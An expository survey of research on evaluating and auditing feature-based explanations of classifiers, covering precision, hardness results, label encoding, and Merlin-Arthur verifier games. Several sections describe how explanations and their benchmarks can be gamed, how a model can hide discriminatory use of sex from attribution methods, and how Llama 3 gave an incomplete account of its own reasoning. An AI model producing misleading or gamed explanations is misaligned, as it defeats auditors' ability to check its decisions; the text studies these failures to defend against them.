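| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is plausible except for the last row, where both true values are 1. Every review is different, so highlighting all the words never produces a match. Rare explanations must also have lowered the other scores. The estimate for the first word is 0.37, but with two classes, true consistency is at least ½ for any explainer, because two random members of a group agree at least half the time. A low score can therefore mean that an explanation is unfaithful or that the sample was too small to measure its faithfulness.

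Experiments with decision trees showed how sample size affects the estimated score. Each tree served as the explanation of its own predictions, so the correct score was 1. A few samples were enough for a tree with 64 leaves, but one with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach 0.9.

SHAP scores are almost always unique, and SHAP's estimated consistency was at most 0.03 on each of the six datasets tested. The coarsest rounding of the scores raised the estimate to 0.95 on census data but left it at 0 on a chess dataset.

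Both measures depend on the data distribution as well as on f. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations, one with more low earners and one with more high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one population and SHAP in the other, so a ranking of methods from one hospital or country may not hold in another.

Later work has built consistency into the model. *DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a treatment would help a given person. It generates a rule that describes the person, finds the training records that satisfy the rule, and compares the treated and untreated ones, so two people with the same rule always get the same estimate. It was slightly less accurate than the best models without explanations.

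### The difficulty of finding small precise features

Finding a small precise feature can take too long, even with full knowledge of f and the data distribution. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study inputs of d independent fair bits and a classifier written as a logical formula in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They ask whether some set of at most k coordinates has precision at least δ for f at a given input.

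This question is hard because there are usually too many candidate sets to try them all, and checking even one exactly requires counting the completions on which f keeps its output. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues prove that for ½ ≤ δ < 1, the question is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which combines the search (NP) with the counting (PP). *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that researchers assume this class is much harder than NP or PP alone.

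Approximating the precision avoids the counting problem. To tell a precision of at least δ from one below δ − 0.1, it is enough to fill in the features outside the subset at random 220 times and record how often f's output stays the same. This gives the right answer with probability at least ⅔, and repeating the test makes it more reliable.

Finding a small set remains hard. Returning all d coordinates always works, and gives a set at most d times larger than necessary. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0. So a fast algorithm can't guarantee a much better result than returning the whole input.

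The proof turns the search into a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a logical formula true. For a formula with ten variables, it replaces each variable with seven bits that must all be 1 for the variable to be 1. The input to explain is all 1s. Fixing a variable's seven bits makes the variable 1, while leaving them random makes it 0 more than 99% of the time. Choosing which bits to fix therefore amounts to choosing an assignment.

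The classifier outputs +1 if this assignment makes the formula true, or if every bit in a separate long block is 1. If the formula has a solution, a feature of at most 70 bits has a precision of 0.9. If it has none, each block bit that is left random halves the precision, so a feature with a precision of 0.9 must contain the whole block. An algorithm that could reliably tell a short feature from a long one would solve the satisfiability problem.

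Classifiers with a simpler structure are easier to explain. For decision trees, where adding up the leaves gives the precision of any set, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the question about sets of size k drops from NP^PP to NP. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) considers whether a given coordinate belongs to any sufficient reason. This problem can be solved quickly for decision trees and is in NP for monotonic classifiers. For random forests and neural networks, the paper places it in a class believed to be larger than NP, but this is only an upper bound on its difficulty.

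Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give an efficient algorithm for explaining arbitrary classifiers. It queries f and returns a small set of coordinates that essentially determines the output, with guarantees on both size and precision. The algorithm uses methods for learning decision trees but never writes out the tree, which could be too large to store. Wäldchen and colleagues explain that this result doesn't contradict the hardness theorem because it relaxes the problem further. However, the bound on the size of the set grows so quickly with d that, for images of reasonable size, it guarantees only a set as large as the whole image.

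Hardness theorems concern the worst case, and the formulas in their proofs look nothing like a trained network. A heuristic may still find small, precise features in practice, but its user has to check their precision. Hardness can also be useful, since it can stop a dishonest selector from exploiting correlations between features.

### Estimating precision on real data

The 220 random completions are valid only because the bits in that model are independent and fair. With real data, the completions must come from the conditional distribution, which is generally unknown.

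The simplest approach is to find other inputs in the dataset that contain z and check their classes. This works for small features. In an experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues on handwritten digits, 13 images shared a feature selected from a "4", and all 13 were fours. This is still weak evidence, because a feature with a precision of only 0.8 would also match all 13 times in more than 5% of cases. In more complex data, a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably appear only once.

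Researchers generate values for the features outside the selected subset, and Wäldchen and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. Filling in these features with independent noise ignores correlations. For example, if someone selects a cat-shaped region of a completely black image and fills the rest with noise, the result shows a black cat. A classifier may then detect a cat that was not in the original image.

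A generative model avoids this but may learn the same biases as the classifier. Suppose the classifier recognises ships by the water around them. When the selected feature is the ship, the generative model fills in water, the classifier outputs "ship", and the feature appears precise. If real ships are always on water, the feature does have high precision for f. The result is wrong only if ships appear on water more often in the training images than in reality, and checking this requires other data.

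Generated completions can be used to estimate only the precision for f, because an artificial image may have no true label. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid modelling the distribution by using two competing feature selectors to bound the average precision.

### Auditing explanations from samples

A company that explains its own decisions has a reason to give flattering explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could detect false explanations by pooling the ones they receive. Their auditor sees n random inputs with the classifier's output and the explanation for each, but cannot query the classifier on other inputs.

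An explanation at x can be represented as a region around x and a simple classifier that is supposed to match f there. The local loss is the probability that the two classifiers disagree on a random input from the region. For an anchor, the region is the box and the simple classifier always gives the same output, so the local loss is 1 minus the anchor's precision for f. An auditor tries to estimate the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ, a chosen threshold.

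The required number of samples depends mainly on the locality λ, the probability of the smallest region the explainer uses. To check an explanation, the auditor needs several sampled inputs in the same region. If a region has a probability of one in a million, a million samples contain only one input from that region on average.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining rough estimates from many regions does not solve this problem in general. They fix the explanations and construct random classifiers so that a few points per region give no information about whether the overall loss is about ½ or slightly higher. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The theorem holds for any auditor and almost any continuous data distribution, and the explanations in the proof have the same form as anchors.

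They also describe an auditor that succeeds with on the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the permitted errors in the threshold and in the estimated share. Because λ refers to the smallest region, a single tiny region makes this number very large, even if that region hardly affects the share.

Regions can be extremely small in high dimensions. In one example, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres of almost equal radius in d dimensions. The middle sphere is negative and the other two are positive. At a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear classifier within a ball either is wrong on at least one sixth of the ball or covers a region with probability at most 3^(1−d). For d = 20, this bound is less than one in a billion. The example concerns explanations such as gradients, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe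 similar examples exist for anchors.

They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy. This does not hold for all data, and they accept that anchors for tables with few columns can be auditable. The short anchor for the farm worker matched 7,438 test records. The longer one matched less than a quarter as many, so requiring more precision can make an explanation harder to check.

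For complex data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving the auditor more access to the model. An auditor who can query f can test an anchor on as many completions as necessary, rather than waiting for suitable inputs to turn up. But the completions still have to be realistic, so the auditor also needs a good model of the data.

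## Selections that give away the label

Precision is hard to estimate on real data, so researchers often instead train a second model that sees only the selected features and report how often it predicts the label correctly. This model may be learning from how the selector chooses the features, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the features themselves are informative.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with images of boats and islands. Half the images show a boat, half show an island, and all contain sea and sky. The selector shows only the sea in boat images and only the sky in island images. A second model that answers "boat" for sea and "island" for sky is then always right.

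In the original data, half of the images that contain sea show boats, so for a boat image, "sea" has a precision of 0.5 and gives no information about the class. In the masked data, sea appears only if the original image showed a boat, so its precision is 1. The second model's accuracy reflects the masked data. In Dasgupta and colleagues' terms, this selector has a consistency of 1 but a sufficiency of 0.5.

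### Training the selector and the classifier together

Such a code can emerge on its own when researchers train the two models together. Wäldchen and colleagues trace this set-up to a 2016 paper by Lei and others on selective rationalization, in which one network selects part of the input and another classifies the input from that part alone. They credit Yu and others with noticing that the two networks can jointly achieve high accuracy with uninformative features.

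Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can favour such codes. They study methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train the pair of networks to give the true label a high probability while limiting or penalising the number of selected coordinates. Their lemma assumes that the label is deterministic, that there are no more classes than coordinates, and that the penalty grows with each selected coordinate. Under these assumptions, the selector picks at most one coordinate per input at the optimum.

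The proof is a counting argument. There are d + 1 ways to select at most one of d coordinates, including selecting none, so each class can have its own selection. The selector computes the class from the whole input and returns that class's selection, which the second network maps back to the class. The predictions are perfect, so selecting more coordinates would only increase the penalty.

In the three-bit example, where the label is +1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1, the selector could return x3 for positive inputs and nothing for negative ones. Although x3 is irrelevant, whether it is selected reveals the label, so this gives perfect accuracy with an average of 0.25 coordinates per input. Selecting coordinates whose values determine the label takes two for each positive input and one for each negative input, or 1.25 on average. The selector that reveals the label through its choice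 of coordinates therefore scores better on the training objective.

Random labels do not prevent this, because a selection can also stand for a probability. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 307,721 possible selections of at most two pixels, enough to convey a probability very precisely.

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The second network identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, which it could not have done from the value of one pixel.

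A related problem affects coordinates that determine which other coordinates matter. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent fair bits. If x3 = 1, the label is +1 when x1 = 1 and −1 when x1 = 0. If x3 = 0, the label depends on x2 in the same way. A selector can show only x1 when x3 = 1 and only x2 when x3 = 0. The second network can then predict the label from the value it receives, and x3 never appears in the explanation. Jethani and colleagues prove that the joint objective favours leaving out such coordinates, which they call control flow features. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level may mean that a heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan omits the troponin level that made the scan relevant.

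### Evaluating with random selections

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose training the second model on random selections. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, learns to predict the label from inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each coordinate. The coin tosses carry no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the values of the kept coordinates. With ideal training, it gives the probability of each label among all inputs that contain the selected feature, which is what precision for c requires. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains a selector against a predictor of this kind.

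| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

These results are for handwritten digits, where guessing among the ten classes is right about 10% of the time. The 11.4% is partly an extrapolation, because random masks that keep about half of the 784 pixels almost never leave just one pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator against 2,048 separately trained models, one for each subset of features, but only on artificial data with 11 features.

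On that artificial data, one feature controlled which others determined the label. REAL-X always selected it, whereas L2X and INVASE selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did. In a test with chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

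### A definition of encoding

These results show that some selectors convey the label through their choices, but they don't say exactly when a selector does so. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide a definition. For a feature selector M and discrete inputs, it is equivalent to saying that M is encoding if, with positive probability, it selects a feature z for which

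P( c(x) = +1 given M(x) = z ) ≠ P( c(x) = +1 given z ⊆ x ).

The probability on the left is taken over only the inputs for which M selects z, while the one on the right is taken over all inputs that contain z. In the boat example, where boats are labeled +1 and z is the sea, these probabilities are 1 and ½.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. Some inputs that contain z must receive a different selection, and the label must have a different probability among those inputs. A selector that always picks the same coordinates fails the first condition, and one that chooses between coordinates by an unrelated coin toss fails the second.

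If a selector is not encoding, a user who sees z can rely on the values in z alone, which Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". But z can still be uninformative, as when a selector always returns x3 in the original three-bit example, which is not encoding. With deterministic labels, a selector whose features all have precision 1 cannot be encoding, because the label is the same for every input that contains z.

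Even a sensible selector can be encoding. In the original three-bit example, the previous section's one-coordinate selector returned {x1 = 1} only for positive inputs, although half of the inputs with x1 = 1 are negative. The one-coordinate limit is enough to cause encoding here, without any joint training.

Encoding can also be hard to spot because the selected words look relevant. Puli and colleagues imagine a review whose writer had a terrible day and thought the film was "not great". A selector could use "not great" to identify the review as negative, then show "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review but describes the day rather than the film.

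### Scores that fail to detect encoding

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if it never gives its best possible value to an encoding explanation. They call it a strong detector if it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

Two existing scores, ROAR and FRESH, are not even weak detectors. As Puli and colleagues define them, both remove the selected coordinates and give the best score if the label can't be predicted from the rest. In the example where x3 controls whether x1 or x2 determines the label, suppose the selector shows only whichever of x1 and x2 determines the label. The label can't be predicted from the other two bits, so the selector gets a perfect score even though it hides x3.

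EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. Puli and colleagues use it to score an explanation by the average log probability that EVAL-X gives to the true label, so 0 is perfect. They prove that no encoding explanation can score as well as the whole input. But explanations are usually short, and among short explanations, the one with the best score can be an encoding one.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

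STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ.

Here φ measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label once the values of the selected coordinates are known. It is an average mutual information, and it is zero exactly when the selector is not encoding. The number α sets the weight of the penalty, and Puli and colleagues use 20. For the same three bits, the scores in natural logarithms are:

| Selected coordinates | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
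|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and the deciding bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the deciding bit | −0.29 | 0.22 | −4.60 |
| Always x1 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Always x3 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Selecting the deciding bit scores −0.29 on EVAL-X because the bit's value alone predicts the label correctly with probability ¾. No selector limited to one coordinate can score higher, so optimising EVAL-X under that limit leads to encoding. STRIPE-X ranks the selector that picks the deciding bit last. When the classes are equally likely, a non-encoding explanation never scores below −0.69 on STRIPE-X, so a lower score indicates encoding.

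The theorem behind STRIPE-X is weaker than the definition of a strong detector. It guarantees that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some α ranks them correctly, but the required α grows as φ gets smaller. If there are infinitely many possible selectors, there may be no single α that works for all of them. In practice, φ also has to be estimated with trained models, and a large α magnifies the errors in that estimate.

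REAL-X is also vulnerable. Puli and colleagues tested it on images with four patches, where the colour of some patches determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it chose the relevant animal picture and left out the colour for every image in the dataset. Training on random selections prevents codes that use uninformative values, but not codes that use partly informative ones.

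Puli and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A final sentence either left the adjectives in place or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for every word on which the selection was based. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the final sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69. The experiment used one artificial template, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary reviews.

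### Raising scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, set out to raise evaluation scores. Their first target was ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. One of its scores, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the classifier's confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words. The other, sufficiency, is the classifier's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the highlighted words alone. (Dasgupta and colleagues define a different measure with the same name.) Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that a higher score is better. With their version, the two scores add up to at most 1.

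Both scores require running the classifier on fragments that don't look like ordinary text. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that distinguishes full texts, explanations and remainders. The combined program returns the original classifier's output for full texts, complete confidence in the predicted label for explanations, and zero confidence in that label for remainders.

On film reviews, this raised one method's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's performance on full reviews. For randomly highlighted words, the sum of the two scores rose from −0.05 to 0.77. Without the detector, the best sum among the other methods was 0.37. Adding the detector works without any encoding because a classifier can behave arbitrarily on inputs outside D.

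Hsia and colleagues also targeted EVAL-X. They took the classifier's prediction for each review and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. The selection used no other information about how the classifier reached its prediction. With ten tokens (words or pieces of words), EVAL-X recovered the true label 83.7% of the time, and with 100 tokens, 92.4%. The classifier's accuracy on full reviews was 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so EVAL-X did not flag these explanations.

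Words typical of positive reviews are evidence of a positive review, so the 83.7% is not simply a mistake by EVAL-X. But the selector shows only evidence for a decision already made. If the classifier labels a mixed review positive, the user will see only its compliments.

Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by searching each review for a single token that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. EVAL-X then matches the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without access to the evaluator, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and combined their votes. The accuracy measure did not detect this method at 50 tokens or more.

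### Explanations that depend on the true label

An explanation can reveal even more about the label if the method that produces it is given the label. Many attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, explain one class at a time, so the user must specify a class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call such methods class-dependent. They prove that if the specified class is the true label, the top-ranked features can predict the label better than the whole input can, which they call label leakage.

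For example, let x1 and x2 be independent fair bits. The label is +1 with probability 0.8 if both bits are 1, 0.2 if both are 0, and 0.5 if they differ. The best guess from both bits is right 65% of the time. Suppose an explanation shows one bit, choosing a 1 if the true label is +1 and a 0 if it is −1, whenever the input contains such a bit. A person should then guess +1 on seeing a 1 and −1 on seeing a 0. This guess is always right if the bits differ and right 80% of the time if they match, so the overall accuracy is 90%. Even a perfect EVAL-X evaluator would reach this accuracy, since it makes the same guesses.

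This kind of leakage requires uncertain labels. In a two-class data space, the whole input determines the label, so no explanation can predict the label better than the whole input does. Encoding can occur whether or not the label is uncertain, and the selector needs only the input to do it.

Using the predicted class instead of the true label removes the leakage on average, because the explanation is then a function of the input and can't add information about the label. The explanation may still make the prediction look too certain for particular people. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath describe a patient whose estimated risk of death is 52%. If a method highlights only the notes that support this prediction, a busy doctor may overlook notes that point the other way. They recommend methods that select features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those given the whole input.

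They also report that popular methods leak the label on clinical data, but at least one of their results may have another cause. Puli and colleagues, including Ranganath, attribute the high scores of short explanations in an experiment with retinal images to a poorly estimated model.

### Preventing encoding during selection

The first of the two conditions for encoding suggests a way to prevent it. If the selected values always determine which coordinates the selector picks, the choice adds no information. A selector can ensure this by revealing coordinates one at a time and basing each decision only on the values already revealed. In the original three-bit example, it reveals x1, stops if x1 = 0, and otherwise reveals x2. This takes 1.5 coordinates on average, compared with 1.25 for a selector that sees the whole input first.

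*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a selector to avoid leakage and finds that existing methods don't meet them. It proposes SUWR, which it describes as the first method proven not to leak.

*Hide&Seek*, from August 2026, keeps joint training but changes how coordinates are hidden. Replacing a hidden coordinate with a fixed value reveals to the second network which coordinates the selector chose. *Hide&Seek* instead aims to choose replacement values so that the altered inputs follow the original data distribution and the network can't distinguish original values from replacements. The paper states that drawing replacements from the conditional distribution guarantees no leakage. But that distribution is generally unknown for real data, which is also a problem when estimating precision.

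Joint training can mislead even when the dataset contains no misleading correlations. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) find that the selector can create a correlation between a piece of text and a label that are unrelated in the original data. They attack the predictor to find such correlations, then train it not to rely on them. In the boat example, an adversarial selector could expose the code by showing the second model the sky from a boat image, which the model would classify as an island. Their method significantly outperformed other recent rationalization methods on six text and two graph datasets.

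## Guaranteeing informative features with a cooperative and an adversarial selector

Wäldchen and colleagues also use an adversary to stop a selector and a classifier from agreeing on a code, such as showing the sea for images of boats and the sky for images of islands. They prove that if the adversary rarely succeeds, the selected features are informative on most inputs. Their system, the Merlin-Arthur classifier, is named after a type of interactive proof in complexity theory in which a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier.

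### The three players

Features here are partial inputs, and the players are three programs:

- Merlin is a feature selector that picks a feature of the input x to convince Arthur of the true class c(x).
- Morgana is a feature selector that picks a feature of x to convince Arthur of the wrong class.
- Arthur is a classifier that receives one feature and answers −1, +1 or "don't know".

Arthur sees neither the rest of the input nor who sent the feature, so he always gives the same answer to the same feature, which lets Morgana defeat a code between him and Merlin. In the three-bit example, where the label is +1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1, suppose Merlin uses the code from the previous section and shows x3 for positive inputs and nothing for negative ones. Morgana can then show x3 for negative inputs and nothing for positive ones, and Arthur will get every input wrong. Arthur can avoid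 these errors by answering "don't know" in both cases, but then Merlin can't get him to give the correct label either.

Merlin therefore needs features that Morgana cannot find in inputs of the other class. If features may contain two coordinates, Merlin can show {x1 = 1, x2 = 1} for positive inputs and {x1 = 0} or {x2 = 0} for negative ones. None of these features occurs in an input of the other class, so Arthur can safely accept them.

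### Completeness and soundness

Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the true class when Merlin selects the feature. Soundness is the probability that Arthur does not give the wrong class when Morgana selects it, so "don't know" counts as a success. Wäldchen and colleagues calculate each probability separately for the two classes and use the lower value, so failure on a rare class still lowers the score.

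Neither completeness nor soundness is very informative on its own. The code based on x3 has a completeness of 1 and a soundness of 0. If Arthur always answers "don't know", soundness is 1 and completeness is 0.

Anyone with labelled test data can measure completeness and soundness by running the three programs on each input and counting the results. Unlike precision, they require only the test input and its label, so nobody has to find other inputs with the same feature, model the data distribution or generate the missing pixels.

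The sampling error is also easy to limit. With N test inputs from each class, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true error rates exceed the measured ones by at most √(ln(4/η)/(2N)). This is about 2 percentage points for 5,000 inputs per class and η = 0.05. The test inputs must be a random sample from 𝒟. The result applies only to the Morgana used in the test, and a stronger one might find misleading features that it missed.

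### The min-max theorem

Fix any Merlin. Arthur fails on an input x if the answer to Merlin's feature is not c(x), or if the answer to Morgana's feature is the wrong class, −c(x). Let ε_M be the lowest failure probability that any Arthur can achieve against the best Morgana:

ε_M = min over Arthur, max over Morgana, of P(Arthur fails on x).

By the theorem, Merlin's features have an average precision of 1 on a set D′ of inputs whose total probability is at least 1 − ε_M. Within D′, the selected feature therefore determines the label.

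To prove this, take an Arthur that achieves ε_M and the best Morgana against it, which shows a misleading feature whenever the input contains one. Remove every input on which Arthur fails, and call the rest D′. Take two inputs x and y in D′, where x contains M(y), the feature that Merlin selects for y. Arthur answers c(y) when shown this feature, because Arthur does not fail on y. If x belonged to the other class, this answer would be wrong for x. Morgana would then succeed on x, so x would not be in D′. Therefore x and y have the same class.

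The proof makes no assumption about how Merlin selects features or how the coordinates are correlated. It also applies when Arthur is a trained network rather than the best possible classifier, because any Arthur that fails with probability ε against the best Morgana gives a set D′ of probability 1 − ε. But the proof does require the best Morgana, which in general means searching through every allowed feature. This is feasible for the census table with 14 columns, but not for images.

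The guarantee holds only on D′. Suppose each feature in the three-bit example contains just one coordinate, and Merlin shows {x1 = 0} or {x2 = 0} for negative inputs and {x1 = 1} for positive ones. If Arthur answers +1 to {x1 = 1}, Morgana can use that feature to mislead him on inputs that begin with 1, 0. These make up a quarter of the data, and no other Arthur does better, so ε_M = 1/4. The feature has precision 1 on the remaining inputs, because only positive ones have x1 = 1, but its precision across all inputs is ½.

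Arthur could instead answer "don't know" to {x1 = 1}. He then fails on all the positive inputs, which are also a quarter of the data, so D′ contains only negative inputs. Every feature, including x3, then has precision 1 on D′, and the theorem holds but gives no useful guarantee. The completeness of the positive class is 0 here and 1 in the previous case, which reveals the problem.

Users may not know whether their input is in D′. If Arthur answers +1 to one of its features and −1 to another, the input lies outside D′ whatever its label. But if Arthur accepts features of only one class, the input could still belong to the other.

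A small ε_M does not ensure a high average precision on the full data, because a few removed inputs can contain many of the features that Merlin uses elsewhere. The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures how strongly features can be concentrated in this way.

### Earlier games with an adversary

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar game for text, with three players for each class. For the positive class, one selector receives positive reviews and another receives negative ones. Each chooses words to convince a discriminator that its review is positive.

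The theorem covers a simplified case in which a review is a set of words that occur independently once the class is known, and the selectors also choose each word independently. The second selector does best by showing each word as often as the first selector does, or as often as negative reviews allow if that is less.

Suppose commas appear in 90% of the reviews in each class, while "superb" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. If the first selector shows commas, the second can match it exactly, and the discriminator learns nothing. If the first selector shows "superb" whenever it appears, the second can do so only a tenth as often. The first selector therefore does best by showing words that are more common in positive reviews, rather than by using punctuation as a code.

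Wäldchen and colleagues consider the independence assumption unrealistic, and point out that if it held, one could simply model the data distribution. The assumption also excludes XOR, because once the label is known, each of the two bits determines the other. They also object that the theorem ignores a word's context, although the experiments by Chang and colleagues do not, and that it describes only optimal players, so one cannot infer from it how informative the features are when trained networks play imperfectly. In the min-max theorem, Merlin sees the whole input and can be arbitrarily bad, and ε_M reflects the consequences.

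A 2021 paper by Anil and others introduced the name "prover-verifier games" for such systems. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the 2021 paper studies when the equilibria of these games correspond to valid proof systems. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Wäldchen and colleagues object that Anil and others assume that a strategy with perfect completeness and soundness exists and that training can reach it. No such strategy exists in the three-bit example with one-coordinate features, because no single coordinate proves that the label is positive.

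The design of Anil and others also uses one prover, which argues for a randomly chosen class. With ten classes, it argues for the correct one only a tenth of the time, so a user would often not get a valid classification. Separating Merlin from Morgana avoids this problem.

### Training the players

For training, Arthur is a neural network that gives a probability to each class and to "don't know". The loss for one input is

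L = (1 − γ)L₁ + γL₂,

where L₁ is −log of the probability that Arthur gives to the true class on seeing Merlin's feature. L₂ is −log of the total probability that Arthur gives to the true class and "don't know" on seeing Morgana's feature. Arthur minimises L, Merlin minimises L₁, and Morgana maximises L₂. Always answering "don't know" would reduce L₂ to zero but make L₁ infinite. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on soundness.

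Merlin and Morgana can be neural networks, or optimisation algorithms that search for the best feature of each input separately. The optimising version of Merlin needs the true label because L₁ depends on it, so completeness measured with this version does not estimate accuracy on inputs whose labels are unknown.

Training isn't guaranteed to find good strategies. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this to ordinary classifiers, where researchers also train with a heuristic and check the accuracy afterwards. Here, researchers check completeness and soundness instead. The guarantees don't require an equilibrium, so researchers can keep good strategies from any point in training.

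Training can be unstable, as is common when players have opposing goals. When Arthur is hard to mislead, a Morgana network gets little useful feedback and can diverge. If Arthur then becomes vulnerable again, the network takes time to recover, whereas a Morgana that uses an optimiser instead of a network finds the weakness immediately. Training is also less stable when features are small, because Arthur alternates between improving completeness and improving soundness.

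*Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* (Turan, 2023), a plan for doctoral research, proposes borrowing stabilisation techniques from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a detector of artificial images. In an early test on photographs of house numbers, Merlin's selections highlighted the places where the digit 1 appeared. Turan concluded that the method would need further improvements to handle complex datasets and tasks.

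### Hiding discrimination in census data

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a company could hire only men and hide the reason. They used census records, with each person's sex as both the label and one of the columns. They removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. Merlin could show one column per person, and a penalty β discouraged it from showing the sex column.

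| Weight on soundness γ | Penalty β | What Merlin shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Successful discrimination |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Successful discrimination through a code |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Successful discrimination, openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | Accuracy of 0.45 |

Without a soundness requirement, the penalty produced a code like the one for boats and islands. With soundness of at least 90%, Merlin either showed the sex feature despite the penalty or hid it, which lowered accuracy. The value of 0.45 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equally common classes, presumably because "don't know" counts as an error.

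The collapse in accuracy also depends on the limit of one column per person. An ordinary network that received every column except sex was right 75% of the time, mainly by using education and working hours. With more columns, Merlin might have conveyed some of this information without a code.

Six ordinary attribution methods, including integrated gradients, failed the same test. When an ordinary network received the sex column, it was always right, and all six methods gave sex the highest score. The researchers then trained a separate network against each method, penalizing a high score on sex. The methods no longer gave sex a high score, even though these networks were still right more than 98% of the time, compared with the 75% possible without the sex column.

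Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness for hiring software. An auditor would check soundness with a separate Morgana, using the software's past decisions as labels. The check is convincing only if this Morgana is about as powerful as the company's Merlin, a condition that the relative success rate makes precise.

### Correlations and labels that the game cannot correct

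When the researchers restored the columns for marital status and relationship, Merlin could achieve a completeness of 71% while hiding the sex column, mostly by showing the relationship column. This is consistent with the theory, since relationship is informative about sex in these data. Morgana prevents Merlin from creating new correlations through the choice of features, but cannot remove correlations already in the data, such as the one between ships and water in the earlier example. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using a column such as relationship is discrimination.

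The theory also requires deterministic labels. Suppose two people have identical records but different labels. Any feature that convinces Arthur of one person's label will mislead Arthur about the other, so Arthur must fail on at least one of them. This problem affects only 0.6% of the data when predicting income from the census records, but it would affect every input in the earlier examples with Gaussian noise.

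### Concepts instead of pixels

The game is difficult to play with the pixels of large images, so the Neural Concept Verifier, which Turan and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, uses lists of recognisable concepts instead. A pretrained network translates images into concepts and stays fixed while Merlin, Morgana and Arthur train. Merlin and Morgana each select 12 concepts for computer-generated scenes or 32 for photographs, and Arthur sees only those. Merlin is a network that doesn't need the label, so completeness here is the accuracy on new images.

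Turan and colleagues compared it with a pixel-based version, an ordinary image network, and concept bottleneck models, which predict the class from all the concepts. The table gives completeness, or accuracy for models without a Merlin, in percent. The first two datasets contain computer-generated scenes, and the others photographs.

| Dataset | Pixel version | Neural Concept Verifier | Linear concept model | Non-linear concept model | Ordinary network |
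|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.1 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
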